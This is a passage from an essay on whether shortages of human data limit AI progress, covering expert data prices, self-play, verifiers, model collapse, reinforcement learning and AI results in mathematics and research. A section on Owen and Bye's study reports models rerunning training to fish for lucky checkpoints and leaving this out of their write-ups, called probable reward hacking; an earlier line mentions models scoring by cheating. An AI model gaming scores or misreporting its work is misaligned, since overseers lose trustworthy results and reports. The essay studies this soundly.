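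Patel replies that a small share of spending can still be essential. Oil is about 1.5% of the economy, he says, but the economy would stop without it. This answers the claim that experts are unimportant because they are cheap. However, Greenblatt's estimate allows for $100 million of expert work a year at each company. Models may need some expert data without needing ever more, just as an economy can need oil and still grow almost as fast with somewhat less of it.

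Patel also argues that developers of open models have caught up with the leaders within about four months because data is the main source of progress. These developers can train on a leading model's answers, but they can't copy its design or training tricks the same way. This is weak evidence that data matters most, because training on those answers passes on some of the model's ability whether it came from experts, algorithms or computing power.

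The prices AI companies pay show that they value this work. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build RL environments. They report that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and that a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A copy of a simple website for models to practise on costs about $20,000, while one interviewee put a good copy of the messaging program Slack at about $300,000. Exclusive access costs four or five times as much.

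Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. If all of it went to tasks, that would buy between 500,000 and 5 million at the usual prices. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A good task can be worth its price because a bad one also wastes the computing power that developers spend on it during training, which is about $2,400 per task according to the environment builder Mechanize.

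Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), in *Sweatshop data is over*, argue that models' lack of experts' unwritten knowledge now holds back AI progress, and that capturing this knowledge will take skilled specialists working full-time for months. All three worked at Mechanize when they wrote this, so they had an interest in the claim. Google seems to have found the argument convincing. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reported in August that the company was negotiating a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion, and *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (Sina, 2026) reported in September that the deal was complete.

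Patel uses the price as evidence for the value of expert data, though iFeng's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026) lists him among Mechanize's investors. The article also reports that the planned deal would give Google some of Mechanize's staff and a non-exclusive right to use its technology. Google would thus be paying largely for people who know how to build good environments, which fits Greenblatt's view at least as well as Patel's.

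Both sides could learn more from an experiment that Greenblatt suggests. One team would refine a model with today's methods and very little expert data, and another would use 2024 methods and a great deal of expert data. Greenblatt expects today's methods to do quite well.

Money doesn't solve every supply problem. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work, and that it took many rounds of revision to stop models from getting high scores by cheating. A task also has to suit the model's current ability. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the usual training methods give the model nothing to learn from. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed on a task at least 2% or 3% of the time. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, compared with 6% for a model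 that succeeds 0.1% of the time.

Tasks therefore become less useful for training as models improve. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time and moving on to harder ones. If a model never solves a task, the task may be too hard for now or impossible. Developers can find out which by asking another expert to solve it without seeing the answer, but they will need another method for tasks beyond the best human experts.

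## Whether machines can make data harder than people have written

When human experts can no longer supply harder tasks, developers can train models on the models' own output. A model can learn something new this way if a proof checker, an opponent or some other test separates the good output from the bad. Without a test, models that learn from one another tend to get worse. In mathematics, AI systems now write proofs that specialists had failed to find for decades. The argument that a shortage of human data caps what models can do is therefore wrong about proving theorems, although it may still hold for work that is harder to check.

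### What a model's own output lacks

Suppose a model gets 60% of long multiplications right, and developers train a second model to imitate its answers to a million of them. The second model will also be right about 60% of the time, because nothing in the data marks the wrong answers. If the developers first use a calculator to find and discard the 400,000 wrong answers, the second model will probably do better than the first. Each check adds at most one bit of information that the first model's output did not contain, namely whether the answer is right.

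The winner of a game or the result of an experiment can provide the same kind of information. Thinking for longer can too, even without new information from outside. A model that can't multiply 83 by 97 in one pass can write out the steps, which gives it a correct example to learn from. In the strict mathematical sense, this creates no information, because the question already determines the answer, but the model didn't have the answer before working it out. This fits Finzi and colleagues' view that the structure in data depends on the learner's computing power.

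### Self-play

In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go player in the world without seeing a single human game. It started with a neural network that played at random, and then repeated four steps:

1. Before each move, the program looked ahead through 1,600 simulations, using the network to suggest moves and judge positions.
2. It chose a move that had done well in the simulations, and played both sides until one won.
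3. Training adjusted the network to predict the moves that the search had favoured and the winner of the game.
4. The improved network guided the search in the next games.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

The rules of Go determined who won each game, and the search found better moves than the network could find by itself. After a longer run of 40 days, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the network without search had a rating of 3,055. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so a gap of 2,130 means odds of about 200,000 to 1. The network was always learning from a much stronger player, which was the same network combined with search. The difficulty was also always right, because a player wins about half its games against a copy of itself.

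Language is harder to learn this way. Two players who move at random still produce a winner, so learning can begin with the first game, but a program that writes random tokens will almost never produce a valid proof. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning for language models therefore starts from a pre-trained model, whose attempts are at least sensible. They suspect that this also holds the model back, because it rarely tries anything far from what it learned in pre-training, and when it does, the attempt is usually nonsense and training discourages it.

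### Learning from checked answers

For many hard problems, checking an answer is far easier than finding one, so developers can build a verifier before anyone has a solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of such problems that were unsolved when posed. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows within seconds, but it could not feasibly try every possible grid, because the number of grids has more than 134,000 digits.

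Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try. The chance that it fails 500 times in a row is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so it finds at least one correct answer 99.3% of the time. That answer and the reasoning that led to it become new training data.

A common training method, GRPO, scores each attempt against the others on the same problem:

A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

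Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and A sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from the attempt. If 5 of the 500 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.1, so A is about +10 for each correct attempt and −0.1 for each wrong one. If every attempt fails, r equals the mean for all of them, and the model learns nothing from them.

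That is almost certain to happen if the model has a one-in-a-billion chance of success on each try. It would need about 5 billion tries for the same 99.3% chance of at least one success. The table shows how quickly the method stops working as problems get harder. The last column gives the average information from checking one attempt, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the chance of success.

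| Chance of success per try | Chance of at least one success in 500 tries | Bits of information per try |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 100% | 1 |
| 10% | Almost 100% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 99.3% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 39% | 0.01 |
| 1 in a million | 0.05% | 0.00002 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00005% | 0.00000003 |

Developers therefore need tasks of graded difficulty. If a proof takes three ideas and the model has a one in 1,000 chance of finding each, its chance of finding all three in one try is one in a billion. If the developers also have three easier problems that each take one of these ideas, 5,000 tries at each problem will nearly always produce a solution. If practice on problems like these then makes the model use each idea half the time it is needed, the model will solve the original problem in one try out of eight. Ideas rarely separate so neatly, and a model seldom learns so much from a single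 success, but even a much less efficient version of this process would take far fewer tries than working on the hard problem alone.

Lifan Yuan and colleagues found some direct support for this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They taught a model rules for changing strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that required applying two rules in succession. The model learned to handle pairs of rules it had not practised together and chains longer than any in its training.

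*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a way to train a model on problems that it never solves. The method orders problems by difficulty and adds guidance from a teacher, and it increased the share of problems that a model could solve within 256 tries. Ordering problems by difficulty can help at any level, but a teacher is harder to find for problems that no person or existing model can solve.

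### Learning from longer thought

AlphaGo Zero learned to immediately choose moves it had previously found only by searching, and developers can train language models in a similar way. They let the model work on a problem at length, keep the best results, and train it to reach them with less work. The next time the model thinks at length, it is more capable from the start.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) provides some evidence of how much extra thinking can help. The study compares 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. Yang chose physics and mathematics problems on which training had improved results within a 4,000-token limit. Within that limit, the starting models were right 44% of the time and the trained models 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models were right 80% of the time. On problems chosen the same way with an 8,000-token limit,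 extra thinking raised the starting models' score from 38% to 59%, compared with 65% for the trained models.

A model's longer answers can be much better than its quick ones, so it can improve by training on them. But this fails when more thinking doesn't improve the answer. A model that has learned the wrong boiling point for a liquid may use the extra time to build an elaborate argument for that number, and training on the argument would make the mistake harder to remove.

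### Model collapse

Model collapse is the deterioration that can occur when models train on other models' output without a good test of its quality. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it write the same amount of text, trained a new model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data, performance deteriorated only slightly.

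Rare material disappears first. Suppose one article in a collection of a million explains a difficult theorem. Even if each model reproduces the mixture of subjects perfectly, there is about a 37% chance that the next million articles will include none on the theorem. Later models cannot recover the theorem from text that omits it, so the chance that it has disappeared rises to 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. Models that favour the most probable tokens lose rare material even faster. Demanding text is a small part of any collection, so collapse would probably destroy much of the most valuable material early.

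The results are very different if developers add synthetic data to human data instead of replacing the human data. *Collapse or Thrive* compares three ways of training successive generations of models. When each generation trained only on the last one's output, the models collapsed. When each generation trained on all the earlier data, including the human data, the models remained stable even as the human share approached zero. When the data accumulated but each model trained on a fixed-size sample of it, performance declined slowly.

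In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues analyzed linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. They proved that if each generation's data replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates instead, the nth generation makes up only 1/n of the total and adds at most 1/n² as much error as the first. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error never rises above about 1.64 times its original level.

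A more recent experiment comes closer to what may be happening on the web. In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama and Gemma models in six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data and the researchers added a fixed amount of new human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about 15%. They noticed that models are unusually confident when predicting their own text, so they changed training to ignore any token to which the model already gave more than a certain probability, such as 90%. Models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reports the same method and figure from a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

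Theoretical work suggests that even less may be enough. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that errors grow exponentially without enough real data or some other safeguard. Under the paper's assumptions, a model can prevent this by filtering its output according to its own confidence. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports that a single data point from the outside world might prevent collapse in every case.

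Collapse is therefore avoidable, which makes it a weak argument for a cap on machine intelligence. But avoiding it only keeps models from getting worse. A model that filters data by its own confidence will keep its confident mistakes, and rewriting an encyclopedia will not produce a theorem missing from it.

### Synthetic text in pre-training

Synthetic data for pre-training mostly helps models learn more from what people already know. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of text. Training only on web pages rephrased by another model was no better than training on ordinary pages. But when there was plenty of data, models trained on a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster. Training only on synthetic textbooks gave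 noticeably worse results in many subjects. Larger models did not necessarily write better training text than models with about 8 billion parameters.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported a similar benefit in its 2025 technical report on the model Kimi K2. After training ten times on the same factual text, a model answered about 24% of the questions on a factual test correctly. After training once on each of ten rephrased versions, it answered about 29% correctly. The rephrased versions contained no new facts, but the variety apparently helped the model learn the facts instead of the wording.

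These gains delay a shortage of text, but they don't show that models can write harder text than people do, since a rephrased proof is no more advanced than the original. OpenAI used three earlier models to make data for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, so the practice has reached the leading models, but that doesn't show how much of the data was harder than what people have written.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

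Training on checked answers could in principle extend a model's abilities, but researchers disagree about whether it does in practice. Reinforcement learning can only reward something the model has done at least once, so it may bring out abilities the model gained in pre-training without adding new ones.

Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many tries at each problem. They reasoned that if a model could solve a problem within 256 tries before training, then solving it in one try after training isn't a new ability. The table shows their results for a 7-billion-parameter model at different stages of reinforcement learning on mathematics.

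| Training steps | Training problems, one try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, one try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training more than quadrupled the model's single-try success rate on the training problems, but slightly reduced the number it could solve at all. With many tries at the 30 problems in a 2024 competition, the starting model solved 23 and a trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

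Both things can happen if, for example, training raises a model's chance of solving one problem from 10% to 80% and lowers its chance on another from 1% to zero. Its average chance of solving a problem then rises from 5.5% to 40% with one try, but falls from 96% to 50% with 256 tries. The model could easily lose the ability to solve problems like the second one, because Yue and colleagues normally sampled only 8 attempts per problem during training. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all 8 fail 92% of the time. Success on other problems also makes the model's attempts less varied. When the researchers sampled 32 attempts per problem during training, the trained model solved more problems in 128 tries, although the starting model still overtook it given enough tries.

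Some critics think the comparison gives starting models too much credit, because a model with hundreds of tries can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct. On that measure, trained models did better than starting models at every number of tries. The objection is fair for mathematics problems with short numerical answers, but it doesn't explain why Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess would rarely pass a full set of tests. They also read the starting model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24.

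Others reply that the training was too short. Yang notes that another group has reported that models could solve a wider range of problems after prolonged training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports a modest version of this claim. Its first result agrees with Yue and colleagues. Within 64 tries, the starting model could solve all 29 school mathematics problems that one model solved only after training. Short training mostly taught models to format their answers correctly, while longer training produced a small but real improvement in reasoning.

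Yang's study of 20 models is less encouraging. It divides each improvement into three parts: finishing more answers before the token limit, getting more of the finished answers right, and solving problems that the starting model had failed in eight finished attempts. The third part never added more than 2.1 percentage points, after allowing for problems that only the starting model solved. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. One of the models, ProRL v2, had undergone prolonged training, but its whole improvement on physics came from finishing before the token limit.

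Some evidence also suggests that training works differently near the limit of a model's ability. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the dispute, concludes that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens skills a model already has, but may produce new behaviour on problems it can almost solve, which is consistent with the arithmetic of rare successes. Yue and colleagues also found that training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions increased the number of problems it could solve, however many tries it was given. One model's discoveries can therefore widen the abilities of others.

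For superintelligence, the distinction between reliability and new ability matters less than it seems. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the proof about once in 5 billion tries. If training raises its success rate on each step to 99%, it will complete the proof 37% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now prove a theorem that was practically out of reach before. Developers can then add that proof to the training data and repeat the process on longer problems. The experiments mostly measured a single round of training on a fixed range of problems, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about where many rounds would lead.

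### Mathematics as a test

The most direct evidence of what machines can do beyond the human examples they learn from is in mathematics. Programs such as Lean can check a proof line by line, and old unsolved problems are an unusually good measure of human limits because many able people have tried to solve them.

AI made rapid progress in mathematics in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. This took 88 hours, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026).

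On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed the release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Most results took about three hours of ordinary computing, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 each. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which shows why mechanical checking is valuable when machines produce proofs faster than people can read them.

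One of the proofs concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It limits where the zeta function can equal zero, and so how far the number of primes below x can differ from a standard estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the error is at most roughly x^(1/2). Before October, nobody could prove a bound of the form x^a for any a below 1. OpenAI's model proved one with a = 7/8. For x = 10²⁴, that allows an error of about 10²¹, compared with 10¹² under the hypothesis.

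The full proof came on 20 November, as Williams (2026) describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had verified every step. Skilled forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Problem by the end of the year, and the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

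A count of famous problems gives a better idea of the overall change. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December, most of them by AI and mathematicians working with it. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the best year had four.

Among the 300 most-discussed mathematics problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release. Most of the results are general proofs, which usually take a long chain of argument. Patel writes that AI progress has favoured parts of mathematics where results are easy to verify, but these figures don't support his example, finding counterexamples.

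### What the proofs refute

The argument for a cap implied that machines' ability would level off not far above the best humans'. This is now false for proving theorems. No person or group has settled important problems at such a rate or across so many branches of mathematics. The premise that all training data comes from minds within the human range is also now false in this field. Alpöge's proof alone is probably longer than all the Lean code people have written, according to Williams, and developers can train on it. Much of the proof must be routine, but as a whole it is one that people had sought since 1859.

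We can't tell from the results how much of this ability came from reinforcement learning, longer thinking or human text, because the companies have not published how they trained the models. The machines also did not always work alone. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he steered the work, starting in an easier setting and then moving to one where he might be able to combine two ideas. Claude suggested a key step late in the proof.

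The evidence that machines have surpassed people is also weaker for the depth of a single idea than for speed and range. Williams reports that another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and shared it with colleagues months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, one determined person was able to prove the most famous of the 2026 results.

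Many of the proofs seem to combine existing ideas in ways that people had missed. The mathematician Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite technique of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026). The paper that established the 7/8 bound describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, though it also proves a new result of a type called a sieve. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, thinks the October papers contain clever new ideas that mathematicians could put to many uses once they understood them.

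The abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that models cannot form basic concepts missing from human writing, therefore remains possible. Tao said in March that people valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Only a new type of mathematics would be clear evidence against the barrier, and nobody yet knows which the proof contains. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a version of the proof that people could read, but gave up after more than 250,000 pages. Even if the barrier exists, it has not prevented a great deal of superhuman work.

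The results also do little to weaken Dearnaley's argument about other fields, because he had already made an exception for those with fast and reliable checks. Even within mathematics, a proof checker can't determine whether a question was worth asking. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Problem without that ability, which is true, but people had posed the problem.

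A lack of good open problems could become a data shortage of its own. Tao (2026) warns that mathematicians and AI are using them up faster than new ones appear. Anyone can pose endless new problems, such as finding a very distant digit of π, but most are too easy, impossible with known methods, or unlikely to lead to anything else. Training problems don't have to be important, and a model could generate many of suitable difficulty by varying ones it has already solved. But finding questions that lead to new mathematics takes judgment, which so far has come mostly from people.

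## Whether skill on checkable problems carries over to other work

Proof checkers can grade a proof in seconds, but nothing comparable exists for a research plan or a business strategy. If practice on checkable problems also made models better at everything else, a shortage of demanding data in other fields would matter much less. Researchers have measured some carry-over so far, but it is limited. Training on mathematics improves reasoning in some neighbouring subjects. In AI research, the best model now plans experiments more efficiently than human experts when it has a clear score to guide it, but agents do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what counts as a good result.

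### What would count as carry-over

To demonstrate carry-over, researchers have to train a model only on tasks with a verifier, test it on tasks without one, and compare it with the same model before the training. Improvements in commercial models don't demonstrate it, because developers train them on many kinds of work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) graded models on jobs that their research group does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. But developers also pay professionals for examples of office work, so practice in mathematics may have contributed anything from nothing to a lot of that score.

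How much the new work differs from the training problems also matters. A model that does better on a physics exam after training on mathematics has transferred some skill to another subject, but the exam still has an answer key, unlike the choice of which physics experiment to run. Most controlled studies use exams because they are easy to mark.

### Training on mathematics, testing elsewhere

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning with the models they started from. They calculated a transferability index:

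index = 100% × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain on mathematics).

Suppose a model's mathematics score rises by half, from 40% to 60%, and its score on other tasks rises by a tenth, from 50% to 55%. The index is the second gain divided by the first, or 20%. If the model gets worse at the other tasks, the index is negative. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other fields.

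Because these models differed in many ways, Huan and colleagues also trained two copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy imitated worked solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. Both improved at mathematics, but only the reinforcement learning copy generalised well to other fields. The imitating copy tended to lose general abilities, and its internal activity changed much more than the other copy's. These results are encouraging for carry-over because developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning.

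In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 92,000 checkable problems in six fields and looked at how training in one field affected the others. Models got better at mathematics, programming and science even when trained in other fields, but they improved little at logic puzzles, simulation and reading tables without training in the field itself. Cheng and colleagues think the difference comes from pre-training, since human text includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science but little that resembles the other three.

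If they are right, some of the apparent carry-over comes from reinforcement learning drawing out abilities the model had already learned from human text, as Yue and colleagues argued about mathematics itself. Practice in mathematics would then help least in the fields with the least human data, where it would be most useful. The pattern isn't well established, though. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Can One Domain Help Others?* that mathematics and logic puzzles helped each other, while practice in programming had mixed effects.

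According to Microsoft's technical report on the model rStar2-Agent (2025), the model's score on a set of very hard science questions rose from about 42% to 61% after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. Its score hardly changed on open-ended chat requests, which are closer to work that no verifier can grade and are judged by another model. The chat score was already high, and most chat requests don't need long reasoning, so the result doesn't rule out carry-over to harder open-ended work. All of these experiments also used models far smaller than the leading ones.

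### Experiments with a clear score

AI research is a good test case because it is partly checkable. A researcher can often find out within hours whether a new training method lowers a small model's error, but no program can measure whether the research question was worth asking.

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) tested the part of research judgment that a score can guide. They wrote eight tasks, on topics such as choosing pre-training data and modelling human preferences, and kept them secret so that models couldn't learn the solutions in advance. The model under test planned experiments and interpreted the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same programming model under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard.

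They measured how much computing a model needed to match the expert. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, equivalent to matching 40 hours of the expert's experiments in about 17. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the experts, but perhaps only slightly. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

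The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled more slowly, every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities AI research needs are getting harder to measure.

On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn then hid the score and how the test worked, but not the fact that there was a test. The model therefore had to devise its own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. These drops may measure how much the models depend on a verifier, but with only four tasks they could be due to chance. The experts had also worked with the score in view, so they might have slowed down just as much without it.

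The transcripts also show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it had no good way to tell progress from luck. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much a score varied between repeats of the same run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation.

### A human discovery as the target

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) set models a harder goal. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. The standard was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

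On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. It also made training much slower, and at similar training times it achieved only 15%. That improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would score well by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. If so, models may learn bad habits as well as skills from practice on scored tasks.

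Two newer models had probably read about SDPO during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several poor results. Neither matched the original paper, so the models had trouble making a known good idea work as well as coming up with one.

These results look much worse than Opus 5.5's in TasteVal, partly because the target was harder. SDPO is a published success, which most attempts to invent a training method never become. A typical human team with 3,000 hours of chip time might have failed too. In TasteVal, the models had to match the best of a few people who were also limited to 40 hours of computing. Opus 5.5 is also newer than Sol and Fable 5.

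### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used human reviewers instead of an automatic score. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on model use and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

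The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing setups and running hundreds of experiments, and their opening hypotheses resembled the authors'. But they made poor decisions about what to do next. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after tests too small to be conclusive, and both finished with more than half the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats and continued the same research. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly all these mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions.

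Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Still, one reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand", which is more than a difference in taste. The wider significance is less clear because, as Kirgis and colleagues say, nobody knows how much progress at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research. Much of that progress may come from raising well-defined scores.

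### What researchers hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at tasks from the company's own research. OpenAI estimates that agents working without human help completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March and 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

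If each six-hour task were just two three-hour tasks in a row, agents would complete about 0.46², or 21%, of the six-hour tasks. They do better than that, perhaps because they recover from some of their mistakes, or because researchers give them only the long tasks that look suitable.

AI agents' success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A programmer can test much of that code automatically, while monitoring a training run requires judging whether odd behaviour matters, so agents don't always do best where a verifier is available. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, but that OpenAI considers people "still central to AI development".

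### Choosing the question

Toby Ord argues in his essay *Mathematics Is More Than Proof* (2026) that AI has begun to automate only one part of mathematics. He doubts whether it can ask powerful questions or found new fields.

Patel agrees that the invention of topology or group theory matters more to mathematics than the answer to any one puzzle about points in a plane. But he thinks specific answers matter more than new theory in AI research. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, and it can use a method that works without knowing why. He says the last 15 years of progress in deep learning, the kind of AI that includes language models, needed little new theory. He thinks such progress depends on persistence and skill at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, which is also how AI has made most of its progress in mathematics.

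His example is the Transformer, introduced in a 2017 paper. Many researchers already knew about its central mechanism, attention, which lets a model pass information between distant parts of a text. Patel reports that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic thinks someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier.

TasteVal gives Patel some support. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the AI systems' submissions by originality. None of these, nor any of about 1,600 other experiments, included a component that was missing from the published literature. But the human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% adjusted a standard recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% modified a known component. Capable people can apparently do ordinary research without much invention, at least within 40 hours on one chip. Forty hours is too short to show how people make discoveries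 that take years.

The Transformer example also counts against Patel to some extent. If the pieces were available for two years and many able people failed to put them together, knowing what to combine is a rare skill. Machines could partly replace that skill by trying every combination. Fifty known techniques make 19,600 combinations of three. At five hours of chip time per combination and $2.50 an hour, testing them all would cost $245,000, which any leading AI company could afford. But no company could afford to test every combination in a large training run, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefits of some improvements only appear in large runs.

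The gap between designing a study and choosing its subject is easier to see outside AI research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Patel's answer doesn't help much here, because a political scientist can't run thousands of cheap trials to learn which questions are productive.

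### Unable or untrained

A model that does badly at a task it wasn't trained to do may be unable to learn the skill, or may just not have learned it. If a little help or some direct training makes the skill appear, the second explanation is more likely.

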